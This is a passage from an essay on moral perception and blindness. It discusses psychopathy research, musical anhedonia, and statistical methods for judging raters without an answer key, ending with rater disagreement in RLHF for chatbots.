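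The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the dilemmas alone it was 0.16. For the tests of moral reasoning it was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. If both traits were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that about 54 of every 100 people with above-average psychopathy also judged more unusually than average, compared with 50 if there were no relation.

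Even this weak relation may be overestimated, because the correlation was 0.18 in the published studies and only 0.03 in the unpublished ones, although that difference was not quite significant. Correlations in individual samples ranged from −0.41 to 0.67. But the forced-choice study's null result is not strong evidence against a relation, because a sample of 109 people would detect a correlation as weak as 0.14 only about three times in ten.

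Marshall and colleagues followed the normal practice in research on these dilemmas and treated willingness to sacrifice one person for five as the psychopathic answer. A utilitarian would say it is the correct answer. A strong correlation between psychopathy and that answer would therefore have shown that psychopathic people disagree with most of us about such sacrifices, but not that they had missed anything.

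The pattern is somewhat stronger in what people say they care about. In a separate analysis of six studies, Marshall and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to avoiding harm (r = −0.26) and to fairness (r = −0.17). Similarly, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, found that among 222 male offenders, those higher in psychopathy showed less support for preventing harm and for fairness, but not for loyalty, authority or purity. People with these traits may be partly blind to harm and fairness, or they may perceive harm as clearly as anyone and think it matters less.

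Total scores may also hide effects that cancel out. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, different parts of the checklist predicted opposite answers to moral dilemmas, so two men with the same total might judge differently because their points came from different parts of it.

Later reviewers have mostly been sceptical of the idea that psychopaths cannot make moral judgements. Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020), in *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience?*, reviewed the evidence behind the checklist's use in court, including the claim that it identifies people without a conscience. Sackris quotes their conclusion that psychopaths appeared "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgements, and says that every attempt to replicate Blair's 1995 result has failed. Levy, who is less sceptical, describes a study in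 which people with high psychopathy scores could tell moral from conventional wrongs, but could not reliably use independence from authority to distinguish them. Nobody seems to have established a large deficit in psychopaths' moral verdicts, though a small one, perhaps limited to harm, remains possible.

### Dry palms

Blair also measured a response that does not depend on what the subjects say. In 1997 he and his colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic men, all in custody for murder or manslaughter, and to other men for comparison. They recorded the electrical conductance of the men's skin, which rises when emotion makes a person sweat slightly. The psychopathic men responded less than the others to crying faces but normally to threatening pictures, such as a shark's open mouth, so they were not generally unemotional.

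This is a closer parallel to the PTC receptor than any of the questionnaires, but it concerns distress rather than wrongness. Someone who did not respond to crying faces could still learn that people cry when they are in pain, and think it wrong to hurt them. Someone who responded strongly to a child crying over a vaccination could still see nothing wrong with the vaccination.

Brain scans may offer more direct evidence, but researchers have not agreed on where psychopaths' brains are abnormal. *Aberrant neural processing of moral violations in criminal psychopaths* (2010) reports scans of 16 psychopathic and 16 non-psychopathic prisoners, taken while they rated how serious various moral violations were, and concludes that the psychopaths' brains processed the violations abnormally. Sackris describes two reviews of brain-imaging studies that had 16 publications in common. One found reduced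 activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, and the other did not.

Blair wrote in 2007 that there could be "no doubt" that psychopathy involves a failure of empathy. Researchers no longer take this for granted. In 2025 Larsen and colleagues published a systematic review on whether psychopathic people lack empathy at all (featured in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*).

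### Blind, indifferent or fluent

Suppose psychopathic people usually make the same moral judgments as everyone else but respond less to other people's distress. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that researchers have inferred a puzzling gap between normal moral knowledge and abnormally immoral behaviour from the mixed findings. There are at least three ways to explain such a gap.

One view is that psychopaths know what is wrong and don't care. Maaike Cima and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2010, after psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) fits this view, since the traits affected what people said they would do in a dilemma but not what they judged acceptable.

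Another interpretation is that psychopaths are blind to moral value. Shaun Nichols argued that ordinary moral judgement combines knowledge of rules with an emotional response to suffering, and took Blair's results to support this. On his view, a person without this response might know the rule against hitting but would not regard it as different in kind from a rule about raising your hand to speak.

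Levy defends a third reading, in which many psychopaths have learnt how other people use moral words but do not believe the judgements they repeat. Knowing that something is wrong requires at least believing that it is wrong, so on this reading they lack an important kind of moral knowledge. Levy predicts that psychopaths would deny that certain moral rules bind them if we asked the right questions and gave them no reason to impress us. He does not rely on the internalist's claim that moral judgement must motivate.

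Jeanette Kennett agrees that psychopaths do not grasp the point of morality, but she doubts that a lack of empathy is the reason. She points to people with autism, who may find it hard to tell what others feel but often care a great deal about treating them rightly. In her view, psychopaths lack a concern to act on reasons that hold for everybody. If she is right, a psychopath could learn to recognize what others feel and still not see why their feelings should limit what he does.

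*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews a study that tried to separate people's own standards from their knowledge of society's. The researchers asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable, and asked others whether society would. If psychopathic people differed only in misunderstanding what society thinks, psychopathy should have had the same relation to both sets of answers. The results suggested that they differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. The participants were American online workers, not prisoners, so they had less reason to pretend that they had reformed, but few were likely to be as extreme as Cleckley's patient.

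Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, suggest that the usual dilemmas reveal so little because they test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything for the victim. When Cardinale and Marsh separated judgements about causing distress from judgements about causing physical harm, they found that psychopathic traits did affect judgements. This is some evidence for Levy's reading, or for Nichols's, because the difference appeared where learnt principles were likely to be less helpful.

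Sackris rejects the idea of a selective moral blindness. He argues that the brain has no special system for moral judgement, so nothing could disable moral judgement alone. He also argues that if psychopaths' emotions were weak enough to affect their moral judgement, they should have trouble choosing what to eat or wear, since we rely on our feelings for those decisions too. The first argument is a good reason not to look for a damaged "moral centre". The second assumes that people cannot lose their emotional response to one kind of thing and keep it for others, but some people seem to have lost theirs only for music.

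### People who get nothing from music

In 2014 Ernest Mas-Herrero and colleagues compared people who reported high, average and low enjoyment of music. Those who reported almost none could hear well and could identify the emotion a piece expressed. While pleasant music played, their heart rate and skin conductance changed less than other participants', which supported their reports. But when they played a game for money, they responded to winning as much as the other participants did.

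*White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* (2017) describes an extreme case, a person identified as BW. On a questionnaire about how rewarding people find music, the comparison group averaged 50 and BW scored −9, almost six standard deviations lower. On a general questionnaire about physical pleasures, 21.7% of BW's answers to items unrelated to sound indicated a lack of pleasure, close to the comparison group's average of 16.8%. On the items about sound, the figure was 90.9% for BW and 19.6% for the comparison group.

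Brain damage can also impair the emotional response to music in particular, as *Brain disorders and the biological role of music* explains. Someone who stopped loving music after a stroke can compare the two states, as Mill wanted his judges to do. They are also a better witness than the monk or the former nun, because a stroke does not give anyone a new outlook to defend.

The evidence for a missing response is more convincing for musical anhedonia than for psychopathy. People with musical anhedonia have no obvious reason to lie, whereas lying is one of the signs of psychopathy. Researchers have also compared their response to music with their response to other pleasures. Finally, researchers select these people for their lack of pleasure in music, while scores on the psychopathy checklist also depend on the person's crimes.

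Even so, the loss may not extend to every response to music. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged in people with musical anhedonia* (2025) concerns this urge, which researchers call groove and which, according to the title, is no weaker in people with the condition. Someone with musical anhedonia might enjoy tapping a foot to a song but get no pleasure from its melody.

### Whether missing pleasure is missing perception

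BW may still perceive the value of music. Someone with musical anhedonia can hear that a slow movement is sad, and perhaps that the violins came in late. Scheler and Hildebrand would say that he still misses the music's beauty, because we perceive such values by feeling them. A critic of that view would say that he hears everything in the music but doesn't enjoy it, just as someone might see that a chess move is brilliant and still be bored by chess.

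An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Suppose we played people two recordings of the same sonata and asked them which recording experienced listeners preferred. If people with musical anhedonia answered as accurately as music lovers with the same training, they would be detecting the qualities that make one performance better and lacking only the enjoyment. If they did much worse, pleasure would seem to help people notice those qualities, much as McGrath thinks feelings direct our attention to a cruel blow.

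But even someone who predicted perfectly would lack a good that other people have if he could not enjoy music, because much of what is good about music is the experience of enjoying it. On a response-dependence view, the music's value is its power to please suitable listeners, so his inability to enjoy it is also a reason to think that he fails to perceive that value directly. He could know of the power without ever feeling its effect, as Fox knew that PTC tasted bitter to Noller without tasting the bitterness himself.

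Cruelty seems different in this respect, because hurting someone is bad mainly because of what happens to the victim. If everybody lost the ability to enjoy music, there would be much less reason to hold concerts, but realists can say that cruelty would be just as bad if nobody minded it. So musical anhedonia is good evidence that people can lack one kind of evaluative response and keep others, but it does not show that moral value depends on our responses, as musical value may.

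It is also easier to be modest about music. A person who says "music does nothing for me" is reporting a fact about himself, and is wrong only if he adds that other people are pretending to enjoy it. A psychopath who said "other people's pain does nothing for me" might be equally accurate. But if he added that there was no reason not to hurt them, most of us would think he had drawn the wrong conclusion from his indifference.

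### Why agreement can hide blindness

Someone with musical anhedonia can correctly say that Bach was a great composer, relying on what people he trusts have told him. An offender can call assault wrong on a similar basis. Johns and Quay wrote in 1962 that psychopaths know the words but not the music. Marshall and colleagues quote this remark in explaining why a lack of feeling might have so little effect on moral judgements.

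People with normal responses can also reject the usual verdict, like the viewer of *Roots* who dismissed his own feelings. A listener may weep at a Wagner opera and call it harmful nonsense the next morning. Someone who knew only his verdict might think he was unable to be moved by Wagner.

This makes dissent weaker evidence of blindness. In the earlier example, in which 2% of people were blind to a value, a dissenter had about a 9% chance of being blind. That assumed that blind people dissent 95% of the time, which the research on psychopathy suggests may be much too high. Suppose they dissent only 25% of the time, while everyone else still dissents 20% of the time. Among 1,000 people, 5 who are blind and 196 who are not would dissent, so a dissenter's chance of being blind would be 5 in 201, or about 2.5%, hardly more than the 2% for people in general. The other 15 blind people would give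 the usual verdict, so looking for blindness only among dissenters would miss them.

Ana might therefore learn more by watching Ben than by arguing with him. If he winces when the guest's face falls and then says the joke was harmless, he has registered the guest's distress, and she needs another explanation for his verdict. If he doesn't wince, she has some evidence that he lacks a response she has, though he could point out that a good surgeon doesn't wince either.

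## Rating panels: scoring judges without an answer key

Ana can watch Ben's face, but people who run wine competitions or collect ratings of a chatbot's answers usually have only a table of scores and no answer key. Statisticians and anthropologists have found ways to estimate from the scores alone which judges are reliable. These methods are good at identifying careless judges, but worse at telling a blind judge from one who applies a different standard.

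### The same wine three times

The simplest check is to ask the same judge the same question again. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, reports four years of such checks. Each panel of four expert judges received 30 glasses of wine, not knowing that some came in sets of three from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year. About 10% scored the same wine within a single medal group every time. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked.

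If a judge gives the same wine a bronze and then a gold, we know at least one of the medals is a mistake, even if we don't know how good the wine is. The judge may have an excuse, since a dry wine can taste sour straight after a sweet one. But a medal is meant to show buyers how good the wine is, whatever the judge tasted before it.

Whole competitions disagree too. *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) examined 2,440 wines that were each entered in more than three competitions. Of these, 47% won gold in at least one competition, and 84% of those gold medallists received no award in another. Awarding medals at random could produce a similar number of winners. If every competition gave gold to a random 15% of its entries, a wine entered in four of them would have a 48% chance of winning at least one (1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.48). Differences in taste between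 panels might also produce this much disagreement, but they cannot explain why the same judge gives the same wine different scores.

*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* proposes an entrance test based on the repeatability of judges' scores. Few judges at a major competition passed it, and many of those who failed had extensive experience in the wine trade. Hume counted practice among the marks of a good critic, and it may still be one, but years in the trade seem to be poor evidence that a judge's scores are reliable.

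Passing the test is not evidence that a judge can perceive quality either. A judge who gives every wine a bronze will pass perfectly, and so will one who always rewards the sweetest. Blindness can even make people more consistent, because they have nothing to waver about. Fox would have called PTC tasteless three times out of three, but if he had to sort the eight cups, he would probably sort them differently each time. So a blind judge's consistency may depend on whether he is free to say that he perceives nothing or has to draw a distinction he cannot perceive.

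### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If we knew how accurate each rater was, we could weight their answers accordingly. Suppose four people label a joke cruel or harmless, and the two labels are equally likely beforehand. One rater is right 95% of the time, or 19 times for every mistake. The other three are each right 60% of the time, or 1.5 times for every mistake. The accurate rater says the joke is cruel and the other three say it is harmless. If they make their mistakes independently, the odds that the joke is cruel are 19 to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 19 to 3.4. That is a probability of 85%, so the accurate rater outweighs the other three combined.

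As with the earlier sums about dissent and blindness, the hard part is getting the rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without knowing the true answers. They had patients' medical records in mind, where several people may record the same fact differently and nobody can say for certain who was right. People who collect labels for training AI now use the method as well, and Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for one program that does this, sets out the two calculations that alternate. In full, the procedure is:

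1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key, and work out from them how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Work out the labels again, this time giving more weight to the raters who make fewer mistakes. The new labels are probabilities, such as a 75% chance that a joke is cruel.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

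Suppose Ana, Ben and a third rater, Clara, label 100 jokes. All three agree on 65. Ana and Clara outvote Ben on 25, Ana and Ben outvote Clara on 5, and Ben and Clara outvote Ana on 5. If the majority is always counted as correct, Ana and Clara are each right on 95 jokes and Ben on 75. But on the five jokes where Ana and Ben outvoted Clara, the votes of Ana and Clara cancel out because they are equally accurate. The majority's answer then depends on Ben's vote alone, so it is only 75% likely to be correct. Using such probabilities in the answer key lowers everyone's score a little. If cruel and harmless jokes are equally common, repeating the calculation until the estimates settle gives an accuracy of about 95% for Ana and Clara and 72% for Ben.

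But the same 100 sets of answers would be just as likely if Ana and Clara were right only 5% of the time, Ben were right 28% of the time, and every label in the key were reversed. Two people who are nearly always wrong about yes-or-no questions agree as often as two people who are nearly always right. We can't tell from the answers alone which is the case, so anyone who uses the method has to assume that the raters are mostly better than chance. Starting from a majority vote usually builds in that assumption.

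The assumption is reasonable for doctors, because later events confirm many diagnoses. In a dispute about value, it takes for granted much of what we wanted to find out. If a panel of Southern planters had labelled a thousand cases of slavery, those who agreed most with the rest would have scored highly.

The method can still identify the best judge when the others often outvote her. The rater who was right 95% of the time would agree with each of the three mediocre ones on about 59% of jokes, while they would agree with one another on only 52%. Given enough jokes, this difference would show that she was the best of the four. But this works only if the three make their mistakes independently. If they had all grown up in families where mockery was a form of affection, they might misjudge the same jokes in the same way. They would then agree with one another more than with her, and the method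 would score her as the worst.

### Two blocs and two answer keys

Anthropologists have the same problem when they ask people about their culture. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) imagined a researcher who knows neither the answers to her questions nor how much each person she interviews knows. Their model estimates both at once. The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* compares this to losing the answer key to a test and recovering it from the answers of the people who know most. It mentions the medicinal uses of plants and good things to do at a weekend as suitable subjects.

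For some of these questions, the right answer is whatever knowledgeable members of the community say it is. If they all call a plant feverwort, that is its local name. *Cultural consensus theory* therefore describes the results as "culturally appropriate or correct answers". But an answer can be culturally appropriate and still incorrect, as when everyone in a village believes that feverwort cures fevers and it does not.

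The method starts by correcting for lucky agreement. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will agree half the time, so for each pair of raters we double the proportion of agreement and subtract 1. Coin-tossers then score 0 and people who always agree score 1. Suppose five people label jokes, and that they fall into a bloc of three and a bloc of two. Members of the same bloc agree on 90% of jokes, and members of different blocs on 50%:

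- Within a bloc: 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.8
- Across blocs: 2 × 0.50 − 1 = 0

The next step is to look for factors, patterns that account for who agrees with whom. In a case as simple as this one, each bloc has its own factor, and the factor's size is the number of people in the bloc multiplied by their corrected agreement, which is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for the larger bloc and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for the smaller. If everyone were drawing on one set of answers, a single factor would dominate, and the usual rule of thumb is that it should be at least three times as large as the next. Here it is only 1.5 times as large, so the five people do not share an answer key, and the analysis points to two keys, one for each bloc.

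The analysis cannot show which bloc sees the cruelty. The three may be marking jokes that hurt somebody, while the two mark jokes that break a rule of politeness. Or the two may have noticed something that the three missed. The larger bloc has the larger factor only because it has more people, and adding two people who judge as the smaller bloc does would reverse the sizes.

The pattern rules out guessing. If the two people in the smaller bloc had been guessing, they would have agreed with each other only half the time. Their factor would have disappeared, leaving one answer key and two people who did not know it. Since they agree on 90% of jokes, they must be responding to something in the jokes or following the same habit. For example, two people who never found a joke cruel would answer "harmless" every time and agree perfectly.

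The method can also mislead when the blocs almost always disagree. Suppose they agreed on only 10% of jokes, so that the corrected figure across blocs was −0.8. The analysis would then find a single factor of size 4.0, which would look like excellent evidence of a shared key. The smaller bloc would appear to know this key and apply it backwards, but only because the larger bloc had three people.

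### Answers that are more popular than expected

All these methods need many questions. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to overrule a majority on a single question. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, since both sides were about equally sure.

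The researchers also asked everyone to predict how other people would vote. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they knew that the capital was Harrisburg and that most people would guess Philadelphia. As a result, no received a larger share of the vote than people had predicted on average. Prelec and colleagues propose choosing the answer that is "surprisingly popular" in this way.

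They use two biased coins to explain why the rule should work. For example, 60% of people might say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. People know these percentages but not which situation they are in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, about 60% will vote yes, which is lower than predicted, so the rule correctly selects no.

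In tests on 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. In one experiment, people estimated the prices of twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of putting the price above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, so majority voting counted this shared knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular rule in effect reduced the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

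Prelec and colleagues suggest that panels could use the rule to judge artistic merit. But the questions they tested had correct answers, such as the market price of an artwork or the capital of Pennsylvania. The coin explanation depends on people voting differently if the answer were different. Some people have learnt that Harrisburg is the capital, and they would not have learnt this if it were false. If there is no fact about whether something is good, the votes reflect only the voters, yet the calculation still selects an answer. People to whom coriander tastes of soap usually know that most people like it, while those who like it may never have thought about whether others do. In a vote on whether coriander is nasty, "yes" could easily be surprisingly popular.

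Even when a question has a factual answer, the rule can favour the people who cannot see it. Suppose 95 people out of 100 can read the numeral on an Ishihara plate, and they expect 99% of people to read it. The other five are colour-blind and have learnt that most people see numerals where they see none, so they predict 95%. The average prediction is 98.8% and the actual figure is 95%, so "there is no numeral" gets more votes than predicted and wins. This is consistent with Prelec and colleagues' proof, which assumes that people know how the votes would fall in each situation. Here most people have underestimated how common colour blindness is. But we can detect their mistake only because we already know about colour blindness. In a dispute about cruelty, someone who expects to be outvoted may know something the majority does not, as the people who had heard of Harrisburg did, or may just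 have learnt that other people object to jokes he finds harmless.

### Rating a chatbot's answers

Disagreement between raters has become a practical problem for companies that build chatbots. In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a chatbot's answers. Engineers train a second program to predict these ratings, then train the chatbot to give answers that this program scores highly. When one rater calls an answer harmful and another calls it harmless, the engineers have to decide what to train on.

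Anyone scoring judges first needs to know what a rating describes. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on giving AI systems human values and finds that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. The difference matters because a person who says "I prefer the second answer" is reporting something about herself and can hardly be blind to it, whereas a person who says "the second answer is harmless" may have missed a danger.

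One approach treats dissent as noise and removes it, usually by keeping only the majority's label. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, accept this for questions with a single observable answer, such as how often the name Susan occurs in a document, because anyone who gets a different number has miscounted. Other tasks, at the opposite extreme, require people to draw on their own experience and beliefs, as when they identify sexist language. Kraus and Kroll want researchers to keep the disagreement in these tasks, after using clear instructions, practice rounds and short sessions to reduce ordinary errors.

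Rating panels also show how agreement can become an end in itself. Researchers at UCLA once wrote such strict rules for classifying violence on television that their raters agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have defined violence that way.

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) object that a majority vote may discard the answers of the people who know most. They point to systems that wrongly label African American English as toxic or fail to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech. A rater who grew up with a dialect, or has been the target of a coded insult, may notice what other raters miss. Fazelpour and Fleisher do not think belonging to a group is enough to give someone this knowledge. They also think disagreement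 can be useful on difficult questions that have an objective answer, so they would keep more of it than someone who thought it useful only on questions of taste or politics.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested what happens when engineers keep the disagreement among raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. People rating the same answer gave it different scores in 85.3% of cases. This figure overstates the conflict, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different scores. Three people who each chose between those two at random would differ 75% of the time.

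Some differences followed social groups, with men rating the answers 18% less toxic than women did. But neither sex had a shared standard of its own. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among men and 0.38 among women.

The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. This is how much the models' toxicity fell on average, as another AI model scored it:

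| What the training data kept | Fall in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating, taken without regard to the others | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative. Their result is good evidence against discarding everything that people dispute, but weaker evidence that dissenters see what the majority misses. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average does not record who disagreed with whom. People disagreed on 85% of the answers, so keeping only the unanimous ones left much less to learn from. The score came from another model, which matched human experts 85% of the time, so it was another rating and not an independent check on which raters were right.

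Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, looked for groups of raters directly. They had one AI model read some of a person's ratings and describe the values behind them, and another use the description to predict the person's other ratings. In a set of 65,000 toxicity ratings by 160 people, sorting the raters into two groups kept 60% of the information about individuals that was useful for prediction. The figure was 51% for American opinion surveys. Ratings of hate speech and moral judgements were harder to sort into a few groups. Where two groups explain most of the variation, the engineers are in the same position as the anthropologist with two answer keys.

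### Answers without an opinion behind them

Filtering out dissent and preserving it both assume that the raters meant what they said. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that there is often no settled opinion behind a rating. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

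Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. One person in PRISM saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a friendly greeting on three occasions and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The two cases probably differ. Hardly anyone has views about the merits of a greeting, but the second rater may have had real, conflicting opinions, since a neutral answer about West can seem balanced at one moment and evasive at the next.

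In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons within these pairs, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical wording. He may have cared about nuclear accidents but not realised that the second request was dangerous too, in which case his low rating came from a gap in his factual knowledge rather than in his moral sense.

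Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters also judged the requests more harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. This gives some support to removing raters who disagree with themselves, but not those who disagree with others. Even so, removing inconsistent raters may favour people who see harm everywhere, because somebody who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

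A consistency test also cannot detect people who understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Even if both were perfectly consistent, they would still disagree, as Ana and Ben would if they meant different things by "cruel".

### What to ask a dissenting rater

Suppose Ben takes a job rating a chatbot's jokes and keeps marking as harmless the ones that other raters call cruel. His employer could drop his ratings or keep them, but could also ask him some further questions. The answers we would expect depend on whether he is careless, has a different standard or is blind to cruelty:

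| Follow-up | Careless | Different standard | Possibly blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show him the same joke again a week later | His score changes | It stays the same | It stays the same, unless he was guessing |
| Show him two versions that differ only in wording | His scores differ | They match | They match |
| Show him two jokes that differ only in how much they humiliate someone | His scores follow no pattern | They differ, though perhaps less than other people's | They match, however great the humiliation |
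| Ask for his reasons | They are vague or don't fit the joke | He mentions the humiliation and says why it matters less to him | He leaves it out, or repeats a rule he has learnt |
| Ask him to predict other people's scores | He does badly | He does well if he knows how others judge | He does well on familiar kinds of joke and badly on new ones |

Showing raters the same joke twice takes little effort and is the best test of carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even a small number of repeated items would give engineers some information. But a rater who remembers his last answer may repeat it to look consistent, so the second showing should come long enough after the first for him to forget it.

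The jokes that differ only in how humiliating they are help most in telling whether a judge is blind to humiliation or just has a different standard. An employer might pair a joke about a colleague's stammer with the same joke about his hat. If Ben rates the joke about the stammer as slightly worse, he has noticed a difference and gives it less weight than Ana does. If he rates them the same, the employer can make the humiliation worse, for example by adding that the colleague's children are in the room. Someone who merely cares less about humiliation should object at some point. If Ben never does, but his scores drop sharply for jokes that are racist or dishonest, there is some evidence that he is blind to this one value. The evidence would be stronger if he could also say accurately how the colleague would feel, because then his scores couldn't be explained by a failure to notice the hurt.

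His reasons might still support another explanation. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that people who disagree exchange justifications as well as verdicts, and Ben may have a good one. Perhaps he thinks that leaving stammers out of jokes treats people who stammer as too fragile to be teased. If so, he would rate the two jokes the same on principle, even with the children in the room. His employer could test this by asking him about other kinds of humiliation that the principle doesn't cover.

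Ben's predictions of other people's scores show what he knows about their standards. If he predicts accurately even for unfamiliar jokes, he is not missing what they respond to, although he may have worked out their standard without sharing it, as an anthropologist can. If he predicts badly, he may be blind to what they respond to, or he may never have met people who judge as they do. Showing him fifty of their ratings and testing him again would help to tell which, since his predictions should improve if he only lacked experience.

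The employer should ask the raters who agree with Ana the same questions. Some of them may mark down every joke about a colleague, whether about his stammer or his hat, because they have learnt that such jokes get people into trouble. Like Alex, who knew that burning a cat was wrong and felt nothing, they would be giving the usual verdict without perceiving the cruelty. No method that scores people by their agreement with others would identify them.
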